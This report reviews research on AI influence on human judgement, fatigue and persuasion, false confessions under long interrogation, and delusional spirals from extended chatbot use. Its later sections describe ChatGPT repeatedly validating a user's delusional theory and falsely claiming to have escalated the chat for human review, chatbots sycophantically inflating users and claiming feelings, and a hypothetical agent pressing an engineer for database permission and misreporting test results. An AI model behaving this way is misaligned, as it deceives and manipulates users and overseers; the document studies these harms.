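The results show no sign that exposure made people easier to influence. Participants' bias increased throughout the 300 rounds, but across the four groups, the share of disagreements after which they switched did not change significantly. Each answer from the partner seems to have had about as much influence at the end as at the beginning, and these small influences added up. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had already moved closer to the AI would have disagreed with it about different faces.

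#### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether people learn only from accurate sources. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. Participants did 30 rounds alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always right, another overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and the third made random errors that were as large on average as the second's.

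Participants gave their own estimate in each round before seeing the algorithm's. Their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. The noisy algorithm had no detectable effect on bias. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, both the bias and the improvement in accuracy grew from one block to the next.

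People therefore learned from the accurate algorithm and the biased one in much the same way. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. People can be aware that an AI influences them in general and still underestimate its influence when it is harmful.

Half-second glimpses of faces and moving dots are much harder to judge than most things people ask an AI about. Participants had no strong opinions to defend and apparently never learned the correct answers. When the evidence is this unclear, it can be reasonable to learn from a system that seems competent. The effects should be weaker on questions where people have other information. The experiments also do not show how long the learned bias would last.

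#### Bias about people and politics

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. One hundred participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing any generated pictures, participants chose the white man 32% of the time. Those who then saw the AI's pictures chose him more often than before, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

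Practice with the task cannot explain the change, because some participants saw only patterns. But participants answered soon after seeing the pictures, so the pictures may have been on their minds without changing what they would believe the next day.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while they formed opinions on little-known political topics or divided up a city's budget. People who used a biased chatbot moved toward its position, even when that position went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected.

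This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kalla's finding that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had very little effect. Fisher and colleagues gave people a political task and a chatbot to help with it, so the subject always came up, and many participants probably had no firm opinion to begin with. The study tested people in a single session, so it couldn't measure whether a bias grows with regular use.

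### Learning from an AI and losing one's own judgement

Moving closer to an AI's judgements is often a good thing. A trainee doctor who studies a reliable AI's diagnoses may become a better doctor. The worry is that a person may stop noticing the AI's errors, or become less able to do the work without it. Suppose that two doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly before they start using an AI that is right nine times out of ten. After a year, their results might look like this:

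| Share of correct diagnoses | Doctor who learned from the AI | Doctor who lost some judgement |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 95% | 95% |
| When the AI is wrong | 75% | 40% |
| Without the AI | 88% | 70% |

When using the AI, the doctor who learned from it gets 93% of cases right overall, and the other gets about 90%. Both have improved from 80%, and both agree with the AI more than they used to. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong or test the doctors without it.

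*The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies by Lee, Cho and colleagues in which people estimated companies' credit ratings over three sessions. In each of 30 rounds, they made a first estimate, saw an AI's advice and decided whether to change their answer. They also received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Over time, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, their accuracy improved and they gave more weight to the AI's advice.

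This looks like warranted learning, especially since people who moved further toward the AI made smaller errors. They also continued to favour their own first estimates, so they did not simply defer to it. But the feedback could have improved their estimates even if they had ignored the AI. Suppose a company's correct score is 70, the AI estimates 72 and a person guesses 50. If feedback alone teaches the person to guess 65 in similar cases, the distance from the AI's estimate falls from 22 to 7. Measuring how much people learned from the AI itself would require a group that received feedback but no advice.

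People also gave more weight to the AI's advice, which is closer to a rise in susceptibility because it changes how they respond to each new recommendation. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they seem to have used feedback to judge how far to follow the AI. People who trust an AI more because they have seen it do well will usually benefit, but they could follow bad advice if the AI became less reliable or was used for a subject on which it was less accurate.

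Glickman and Sharot's dots experiment gives clearer evidence about learning, because the researchers knew the correct answers, varied the quality of the advice and recorded people's estimates before each piece of advice. People's own estimates became more accurate after good advice, so they were learning. After biased advice, their estimates shifted toward the AI's error, but the average size of their errors hardly changed, perhaps because practice was also improving their estimates. These results don't show that people lost an ability.

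An experiment by K. Bauer and colleagues provides better evidence of lost judgement. As *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes it, people who worked with a system that made predictions followed it more often over time. They did not learn when to overrule it, and they became less likely to reject its wrong predictions. When the researchers took the system away, these people did worse than a control group that had never had it.

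That result seems opposite to the one in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where people became better at resisting an AI's false arguments. But the quiz AI was often wrong, and it gave reasons people could check against what they knew. A system that makes predictions may give no reasons, and if it is usually right, people get few chances to practise overruling it.

Using a chatbot to check the news may also weaken people's own judgement. MIT School of Architecture and Planning's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether headlines and their accompanying images were real. They were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news when a chatbot helped them, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. According to the MIT Media Lab, improvements made with the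 chatbot's help did not, on average, become lasting skills.

This comparison looks at the same people before and after, so boredom or harder items later on could explain some of the decline. The exact size of the decline is also uncertain because there were only 67 participants. But testing people on new items without the chatbot revealed a decline that their assisted scores would have hidden. Judging by those scores alone, they would have seemed to be getting better at recognising fake news.

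## Are tired people easier to persuade?

The evidence that tired people are easier to persuade is weak. Distraction makes people easier to persuade with weak arguments and harder to persuade with strong ones, and tiredness might work the same way. But most of the experiments on tiredness relied on a theory called ego depletion, and when dozens of laboratories tried to repeat its basic finding, they found little or no effect. The experiments tired people for only a few minutes, so we learn little from them about a full day of work or a night without sleep.

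### What distraction does

Counterarguing takes effort, so anything that uses up people's attention should leave them with fewer objections, but also with fewer supporting thoughts. Suppose a weak argument for a new tax normally brings to mind four objections and one supporting thought, while a strong argument brings to mind one objection and four supporting thoughts. If a distraction halves all these numbers, objections to the weak argument outnumber supporting thoughts by 1.5 instead of 3, so the argument becomes more persuasive. The strong argument becomes less persuasive, because its surplus of supporting thoughts over objections shrinks by the same amount.

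In *On resistance to persuasive communications*, Festinger and Maccoby (1964) tested the first half of this idea. Some American students watched a speaker attack fraternities, the social clubs for male students, while others heard the same speech over an entertaining, unrelated film. Fraternity members changed their views more when they saw the distracting film. Students outside the fraternities responded about equally to both versions, probably because they had fewer objections for the film to interrupt. If the film had worked just by putting people in a good mood, it should have affected these students too.

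*Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) also varied the quality of the arguments. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen. The more often it flashed, the more persuasive the weak arguments became and the less persuasive the strong ones. Distraction had made the students worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, rather than more gullible in general.

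These results apply most directly to people who read an AI's replies while doing something else. They apply less directly to tired people, who can often still concentrate when a question matters to them.

### Ego depletion and persuasion

The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) introduced the idea. In one experiment, people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates later gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist the chocolates. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions then did worse at anagrams.

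If counterarguing draws on the same supply as self-control, people should resist persuasion less after any task that requires self-control. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, gave participants either a task that required self-control or an easier one, then a message in favour of a policy they opposed. Participants given the harder task resisted less, mainly when the arguments were weak. Distraction also lowers resistance to weak arguments.

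Burkley (2008), summarised in the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?*, also found in four studies that depletion made people easier to persuade, but particularly when the arguments were strong. Burkley's explanation is that strong arguments take more effort to resist, whereas even a tired person can dismiss a weak one. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make opposite predictions about which arguments will persuade a tired person. Because depletion theory can accommodate either result, neither supports it very strongly.

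Burkley also found that resisting a message left people with less self-control for the next task. If that is right, rejecting an AI's points throughout a long argument could wear people down, and they might then accept a point they would have rejected at the start.

#### Agreeing without acting

In *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (2018), Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood tested whether depletion changes what people do as well as what they think. Their first study involved 98 Israeli students who ate meat. One group spent up to six minutes copying a text in English, their second language, with their weaker hand and without using the space bar or the letter e. The other group copied a Hebrew text normally. Everyone then watched a four-minute video in favour of veganism.

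Afterwards, support for veganism averaged 6.4 out of 9 in the depleted group and 5.5 in the other. In what they thought was a separate study, participants then chose a restaurant for a raffle for a free meal. In the depleted group, 48% chose a vegan restaurant, compared with 52% in the other, so the extra agreement had no visible effect on behaviour. In the third study, Itzchakov and colleagues found signs that depleted people agreed more readily but followed their habits when they had to choose.

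As in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes and actions did not change together. A tired person might therefore agree with an AI's case for changing a routine but keep following it. But if the person is in the habit of accepting what the AI proposes, falling back on habit would make them comply more.

The three studies had only 339 participants in total, and the copying task was not very tiring. The depleted group rated it 3.7 out of 7 on average for difficulty, effort and tiredness combined, which is below the middle of the scale. It would be surprising if such mild tiredness changed attitudes by nearly a point.

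#### The replications

Three large projects tested whether using self-control on one task harms performance on the next. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger and colleagues, 2016) used a single standard procedure. Critics complained that this procedure was unusual, so for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked experts on the theory to suggest better ones. In one of the two procedures they used, people crossed out the letter e in a text, with or without complicated rules, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The third project was *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020).

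The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations. The last column converts this into the chance that a random person from the depleted group does worse than one from the other group. A 50% chance would mean no effect.

| | Laboratories | People tested | Effect | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
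| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |

Only the effect of 0.10 was statistically significant. Vohs and colleagues calculated that their data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3. They had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance. When they included them, the estimate rose to 0.08 and became significant. So there may be an effect, but it is far smaller than the early experiments suggested.

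Supporters of the theory have also revised it. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) now propose that the brain cuts back on effort when it is using energy at a rate it cannot sustain. They no longer accept the simpler idea that it runs out of fuel. The revised theory is more plausible but harder to test, because people who show no depletion may have decided that the task was worth the effort.

#### What is left of the claim

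None of the three projects measured persuasion, so they do not directly contradict Wheeler and colleagues or Burkley. Yet it would be odd if a few minutes of self-control hardly affected people's performance on puzzles and attention tests but greatly weakened their resistance to arguments. In the first study by Itzchakov and colleagues, the effect on attitudes was 0.45 standard deviations, about seven times the effect that Vohs and colleagues found on self-control. Small studies often overestimate effects, because journals have tended to publish the ones with striking results. Brief mental effort probably makes people only slightly easier to persuade, if at all.

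Greater tiredness could still matter. Vohs and colleagues found signs of a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, which might mean that most participants were not tired enough. But the researchers did not randomly assign levels of fatigue, so people who found the first task exhausting may also have been less interested in doing well on the second.

### How tired people can resist

Tired people may also resist an argument without thinking about it. When people cannot examine a message closely, they rely more on simple cues, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are, and some cues count against the message. Janssen and Fennis, in *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (2017), found that people with little self-control available could become more resistant when the situation gave them an easy reason to say no, such as a disclaimer on an advertisement or a sign that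 other people had rejected the request.

A short warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested might therefore help tired users, because it takes little effort to apply, but it could also lead them to reject good advice. The experiments by Janssen and Fennis are also depletion studies, so their results warrant the same caution as the others.

Other cues would help an AI persuade tired people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, a tired reader who skims a reply with a dozen claims may find it more convincing than a rested reader who checks them and notices that several are wrong. A reply that depends on one careful chain of reasoning would probably persuade the tired reader less.

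### The parole judges

The best-known evidence about tiredness and decisions at work comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and breaks for a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

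Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then took the easier option of leaving things as they were. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written decisions were about half as long.

The prisoners and their lawyers were trying to persuade the judges, and they had less success as the session went on. Even if this result is taken at face value and tiredness was the cause, tiredness made the judges harder to persuade, not easier.

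#### Case order and scheduling

The pattern may have little to do with tiredness. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session, and they were less likely to get parole. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that Danziger and colleagues showed in reply that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But they did not report whether it was still as steep.

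Glöckner also showed with a simulation that scheduling alone could produce a similar decline. The simulated judge never gets tired and hears cases in random order, but puts off any case that looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge puts off more of the cases that would end favourably.

Suppose five minutes remain. In Glöckner's example, 12% of the cases that will end favourably are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those that will end in refusal. Favourable rulings make up 36% of all cases, so their share of the cases that still fit is:

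(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The share of favourable rulings therefore drops from 36% to about 13% without any change in how the judge decides. The judge then hears the postponed cases first in the next session, which raises the share just after the break.

This explanation requires judges, or the staff around them, to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. It came back when he also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their main graph, and allowed similar rulings to cluster.

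The simulation shows that scheduling could have caused much of the decline, but not that it did. The size of the drop is another reason to doubt that tiredness was the main cause. Glöckner calculates that the drop equals 1.96 standard deviations, about 50 times the effect that Hagger and colleagues found. In Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges*, a psychologist argues that researchers should dismiss the finding because no psychological process could have such a large effect. That goes a little too far, since tiredness could have had a small effect and scheduling a large one. But the size of any tiredness effect cannot be estimated from these data.

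The story of the hungry judges has nevertheless influenced debates about AI. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that legal writers cite it to play down concerns about bias in automated decision aids. If the judges' rulings did not depend on when they had last eaten, the case for replacing or assisting them with software is weaker than it seems.

### An hour, a day and a lost night

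A few minutes or an hour of mental effort, a full working day and a night without sleep can all tire people, but their effects may differ. The depletion experiments study the first, which is the mildest. Itzchakov and colleagues note that the Hebrew word they used to ask about tiredness means worn down, not sleepy.

The evidence on a full working day comes mainly from records of real decisions, which are more realistic than experiments but harder to interpret. Linder and colleagues (2014), cited by Itzchakov and colleagues, found that doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a clinic session went on. The parole judges, by contrast, became more likely to say no. One possible explanation is that tired people choose the easiest option. Writing a prescription may be easier than explaining to a patient why they do not need one, and refusing parole is easier than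 justifying a release. But the cases that doctors see late in a session may also differ from those they see early on.

If this explanation is right, the effect of tiredness on someone who uses an AI would depend on which response takes less effort. Someone who can accept a suggestion with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it would accept more suggestions late in the day, even if the AI were no more convincing than before.

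Sleep loss is a stronger form of tiredness. It clearly impairs attention, and in one experiment it made people more willing to sign a false confession. They complied by signing, but they didn't necessarily change their beliefs.

It is unclear how far this applies to persuasion by an AI. The main experiments by Hackenburg, Jones, Liu and their colleagues did not vary how tired participants were. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed the AI less as the questions went on, so any tiredness that built up did not outweigh their growing distrust. But the quiz had only ten questions, so it may have tired people much less than a working day would.

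To fill this gap, researchers could randomly assign people to talk with an AI before or after a full day of demanding work, and have the AI argue a strong or a weak case on an unfamiliar topic. If tiredness works like distraction, the weak case should persuade people more in the evening than in the morning, and the strong case should persuade them less. If Burkley is right, tiredness should help the strong case more than the weak one. Averaging the two cases could hide both patterns, because a gain for one might cancel out a loss for the other.

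## What do long police interrogations show about giving in under pressure?

In long police interrogations, people sometimes make false and very damaging statements about themselves to end an unpleasant situation. Often they don't believe what they say, though some come to believe it. The effect of an interrogation's length is harder to judge, because the best-known figures come only from interrogations that ended in a false confession. There is better evidence about lost sleep. In one experiment, a night without sleep made people much more likely to sign a false admission.

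Few people use a chatbot under conditions like these, since they can usually close the app. The research is more relevant to someone who has to keep answering an insistent AI at work, or who stays up all night talking to one.

### Three types of false confession

In *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), Kassin, Cleary and colleagues update a scientific review from 2010, also led by Kassin. They divide false confessions into three types:

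- **Voluntary:** people confess without any pressure from the police, often to protect whoever committed the crime.
- **Compliant:** suspects know they are innocent but confess to escape the interrogation or to get something they want, such as sleep or a phone call.
- **Internalised:** suspects come to believe that they may have committed the crime.

In 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations to taking part in the rape of a woman in New York's Central Park. Each expected the police to release him once he confessed. The teenagers immediately took back these compliant confessions, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

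Peter Reilly's confession was internalised, meaning that he came to believe it. In 1973, when he was 18, he found his mother dead. During hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. He said that the test was giving him doubts, then that it looked as if he had done it, and later described a vivid false memory of the killing. Such beliefs are often short-lived. In Iceland in the 1970s, however, five people came to distrust their own memories after long interrogations and solitary confinement, and their internalised confessions lasted from a month to several years.

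Voluntary confessions involve no persuasion, so they have little bearing on chatbots. The other two types have milder equivalents in AI use. A worker who approves an AI's request just to stop it asking again is complying. It's hard to imagine a chatbot convincing someone that they had killed a person, but people remember routine work much less clearly. If an AI with access to a company's records wrongly told a programmer that they had approved a change last month, the programmer might well believe it.

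### Compliance and suggestibility

Gisli Gudjonsson, a forensic psychologist and one of the review's authors, distinguishes compliance from suggestibility. Suggestible people accept what a questioner tells them or implies. Compliant people go along with a request to gain something or avoid trouble, whatever they privately think.

Gudjonsson's test of suggestibility measures how often people give in to leading questions, and how often they change their answers after someone tells them they have made mistakes. To measure compliance, he uses a questionnaire about people's usual behaviour. People who change their answers after criticism also tend to score higher on compliance.

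An AI could exploit either trait. If it asks "When did you first notice the fault?", a suggestible user may accept that there was a fault. If it keeps telling people that their answer is wrong, they may change it, but we can't tell from the new answer alone whether they have changed their minds.

Kassin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of how suggestibility and compliance relate to false confessions. In studies of real suspects, both traits had a strong link (1.09 standard deviations for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance). In experiments, only suggestibility had a significant link, and it was much weaker (0.33). The larger figures are less reliable because researchers often cannot be certain that a real suspect's confession was false. But experimenters can put only mild pressure on participants, which gives them little reason to comply, so compliance may matter more in real interrogations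 than in experiments.

### How long the interrogations lasted

*The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) examined 125 proven false confessions in the United States. Drizin and Leo could determine how long the interrogation lasted in only 44 cases (the 2025 review gives 47, but the original table lists 44).

| Hours of interrogation | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|
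| Under 6 | 16% (7 cases) |
| 6–12 | 34% (15 cases) |
| 12–24 | 39% (17 cases) |
| 24–96 | 11% (5 cases) |

The average was 16.3 hours, but a few extremely long interrogations pulled it up, and the median was 12 hours. In studies of routine American interrogations, more than 90% lasted less than two hours.

The lengths are uncertain because police recorded almost none of these interrogations in full. Some figures come from newspaper reports that Drizin and Leo could not verify, and lawyers sometimes count all the time a suspect spent in custody as questioning. Journalists may also be more likely to mention an interrogation's length when it is unusually long.

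#### Why these cases cannot give the risk per hour

A collection of false confessions leaves out innocent people who did not confess, so it cannot show how likely a false confession is in a long or short interrogation. Suppose researchers collect 50 false confessions, 40 from interrogations of more than six hours and 10 from shorter ones. If police had questioned 400 innocent people for more than six hours and 10,000 for less, the risk of a false confession would be 10% in long interrogations and 0.1% in short ones. If they had instead questioned 4,000 innocent people for more than six hours, the same 40 confessions would mean a risk of only 1% in long interrogations.

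Long interrogations probably carry a higher risk of false confession than short ones, given how rare they are, but their length may not be the main reason. About 81% of the confessions in the sample were to murder, and police are under more pressure to solve murders, so they may question suspects for longer and more aggressively. Length also depends on how the suspect responds, since an innocent person who keeps denying the crime may face many more hours of questions than one who gives in after an hour.

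Even if longer interrogations cause more false confessions, suspects may not become easier to persuade as the hours pass. Suppose an innocent suspect has a 2% chance of giving in during each hour. The chance of a false confession is then about 4% in a two-hour interrogation and 28% in a sixteen-hour one (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The total risk rises because the police have more opportunities to get a confession, even though the suspect is no more likely to give in during the last hour than the first.

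### A night without sleep

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues avoided these problems in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), an experiment with 88 students at Michigan State University. The students did computer tasks in a laboratory and saw repeated on-screen warnings never to press the Escape key, because doing so could destroy valuable data. A member of staff watched them work, and the key was in a corner of the keyboard where they were unlikely to hit it by accident.

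About a week later, the students returned at 10 p.m. Half of them slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, and the other half stayed awake all night under supervision. All the students had chosen their night without knowing whether they would be allowed to sleep. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a written summary of their time in the laboratory, which falsely stated that they had pressed the Escape key during their first visit. The researchers asked them to type their name underneath to confirm that it was accurate. If a student refused, the researchers showed them the statement again and asked a second time.

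| | Rested students | Sleepless students |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Refused at first, then signed at the second | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed at either request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

Sleepless students were 2.75 times as likely as rested students to sign at the first request. The paper's higher figure of 4.5 is a ratio of odds, which are the number who signed divided by the number who refused. Because the study had so few students, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.8.

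Asking a second time also more than doubled the number of rested students who signed, although nobody had given them new evidence or kept them awake. A quarter of the rested students who had first refused signed at the second request, compared with 18% of all rested students at the first. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that refusing once made them easier to persuade.

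Lost sleep had a bigger effect on students who tended to act on their first thought. Frenda and colleagues had measured this tendency a week earlier with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Neither mood nor careless reading seemed to explain the result. Students who signed felt no better or worse than those who refused. Only two students failed a test of whether they were reading and understanding the materials, and leaving them out did not change the result.

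Students who rated themselves as very sleepy were also much more likely to sign, so Frenda and colleagues suggest asking suspects how sleepy they are before and during questioning. But most of the very sleepy students had probably been awake all night, so this may be largely the same result measured differently.

None of the students knew what signing would lead to, and they were accused of something far less serious than a crime. Many may have signed because the accusation did not seem worth arguing about. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a research review, describes the experimental evidence as preliminary. It also cites Scherr and colleagues, who found that lost sleep increased false confessions to both minor and moderate offences.

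#### Did the students believe it?

The published results report how many students signed but not how many believed they had pressed the key. Kassin and Kiechel's 1996 experiment, on which this one was based, did look at belief. They accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Without a witness, 48% signed a confession. When another student, secretly working for the researchers, claimed to have seen them do it, 94% signed, and many of them came to believe they were guilty. False evidence can therefore have a powerful effect without a long interrogation or lost sleep.

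Lost sleep can also change what people remember. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would add false details they came across after an event to their memory of it. Young adults were more likely to do so after a night without sleep, and both young adults and adolescents were more likely to do so after a week when they were allowed only five hours of sleep a night. Tired people may therefore become more suggestible as well as more compliant.

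### Why people give in during long interrogations

Long interrogations often run into the night, so it is hard to separate the effect of their length from the effect of lost sleep. Between 5 and 6 a.m., after 11 hours of questioning, a US Navy sailor named Danial Williams falsely confessed to a murder. Repeated interrogations may have a similar effect to long ones. *European exonerations* (2026) lists both frequent and long questioning among the things that make pressure harder to resist.

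Isolation adds to the stress. Police trained in confrontational methods question suspects away from family and friends. Kassin and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical discomfort raised people's blood pressure and stress hormones more when they were alone than when they had a supportive companion. The longer people spend in this state, the more they want to get out of it. Suspects who are alone also have nobody to point out that an accusation makes no sense.

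Confessing offers immediate relief, while a trial or prison sentence is uncertain and may be months away. People tend to give too much weight to what will happen soon. An innocent person may also assume that the truth will come out later, which makes confessing seem less dangerous than it is.

*Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that recreated this choice. Students answered 20 questions about past misconduct, such as downloading music illegally. In one group, every denial led to 32 repetitive follow-up questions. Students could avoid these by admitting the behaviour, but the researchers told them that many admissions would lead to a meeting with a police officer.

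A second group answered the same tedious questions whether or not they denied anything, and heard nothing about a police officer. A third group had neither the extra questions nor the threat. The first experiment then measured how long students in all three groups kept working on unsolvable puzzles.

The results suggest that repeatedly choosing between immediate relief and a later risk wears people down, both on its own and combined with fatigue. In the second experiment, some students worked on the impossible puzzles before the interview, but Heemskerk and colleagues found no evidence that this made a difference. This is consistent with the failed attempts to replicate ego depletion. Giving up on a puzzle is also an indirect measure of resistance, since someone may just be annoyed after a tedious interview. The students' admissions may have been true, so the experiments do not show how often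 such pressure leads to false admissions.

### Rules on the length of questioning

In England and Wales, the police code of practice, *PACE Code C 2023*, requires that detainees get at least eight hours of continuous rest in any 24-hour period, normally at night. During interviews, police should provide short breaks about every two hours. Both rules have exceptions, such as when a delay would put someone at risk of harm.

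The code also reduces the reward for giving in. Unless suspects ask directly, interviewers generally may not tell them what the police will do if they answer or refuse to answer. The interview must end once the officer in charge is satisfied that police have asked all the relevant questions and given the suspect a chance to offer an innocent explanation, so they cannot keep repeating questions until they get the answer they want.

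Kassin and colleagues recommend that US police departments at least consider internal time limits on interrogations, which detectives could exceed only with a supervisor's permission. The limits should account for breaks and any time in custody before questioning. Even supporters of confrontational interrogation recommend a maximum of four hours.

The sleep experiments support the English rule on rest fairly directly. No study has identified how many hours of questioning it takes to become unsafe, so any time limit is a matter of judgement. A time limit also would not prevent the harm that false evidence can do in a few minutes. Kassin and colleagues want to ban police from lying about evidence, as England, Germany and Japan already do.

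### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most conversations with a chatbot lack the main features of an interrogation, but some uses of AI share a few of them:

| | Suspect in custody | Ordinary chatbot user | Worker who must answer an AI's requests | Person up all night with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can leave | No | Yes | Not easily | Yes |
| Faces an accusation | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely |
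| Gets relief by agreeing | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Short of sleep | Often | Usually not | Sometimes | Yes |
| Alone | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |

An ordinary user who gets tired of an AI's arguments can change the subject or stop talking, which is easier than agreeing. Compliant responses are therefore much less likely than in a police station, however long the conversation lasts.

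A worker may not have that option. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, asks an engineer for permission to change a live database. If the engineer refuses, the agent explains why the change is necessary and asks again. If the engineer approves, the questions stop and the work can continue. As in the experiments by Heemskerk and colleagues, refusing brings more questions now, while approving might cause problems later. Some rested students in those experiments signed at the second request, which suggests that some people would give in just because the agent asked again.

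The engineer might also approve a doubtful request because they expect a colleague or an automatic test to catch any problem. Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which innocent people were more willing to confess to crashing a computer after hearing that it had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the record to clear them. If the agent wrongly reports that a change has passed every test, the engineer is in a similar position to a suspect facing false evidence, and may sincerely believe that the change is safe as well as giving in.

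Someone who stays up all night with a chatbot can leave and usually gains nothing by agreeing, so there is little reason to expect compliance. Suggestibility is the greater concern, because after a sleepless night they may be more likely to absorb a chatbot's false account of something they read or discussed the day before. Losing a whole night's sleep might not be necessary, since Lo and colleagues found a similar effect after a week of short nights.

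## What happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours or days on end?

Some people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day come to believe extraordinary things, for example that they have made a revolutionary discovery or that the chatbot is conscious. Such cases seem to be rare, and researchers do not know how often the chatbot causes the false belief and how often it strengthens one that was already forming. An experiment that might make people delusional would be unethical, so the evidence comes from individual cases, chat logs, medical records, mathematical models and tests of the chatbots themselves.

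### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed the conversation for the New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He had previously used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice, according to Futurism, and had sold his business during a divorce.

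Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi, and the conversation grew into a mathematical theory that ChatGPT encouraged him to see as a breakthrough. He came to believe that his formula could break encryption, take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He warned cybersecurity agencies about the danger and thought he was under surveillance, while his health, work and family life suffered.

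The delusion ended when Brooks asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the discovery was almost certainly not real. By then his conversation with ChatGPT had passed a million words, Fortune (2025) reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it had sent their chat to OpenAI for human review, according to ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT.

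Brooks tried to check what he was hearing, but he kept asking the system that had endorsed the theory, and even fifty reassurances from it would be little better evidence than one. Gemini may have answered differently because it was a different model, or because it had not taken part in the earlier conversation. This case alone cannot show which mattered more.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for a large share of the messages.

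The researchers had a language model label the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample. The paper says in one place that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Both figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a simple summary of what the user had said as a sign of sycophancy. A more telling figure is that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and such messages appeared in 18 of the 19 people's logs.

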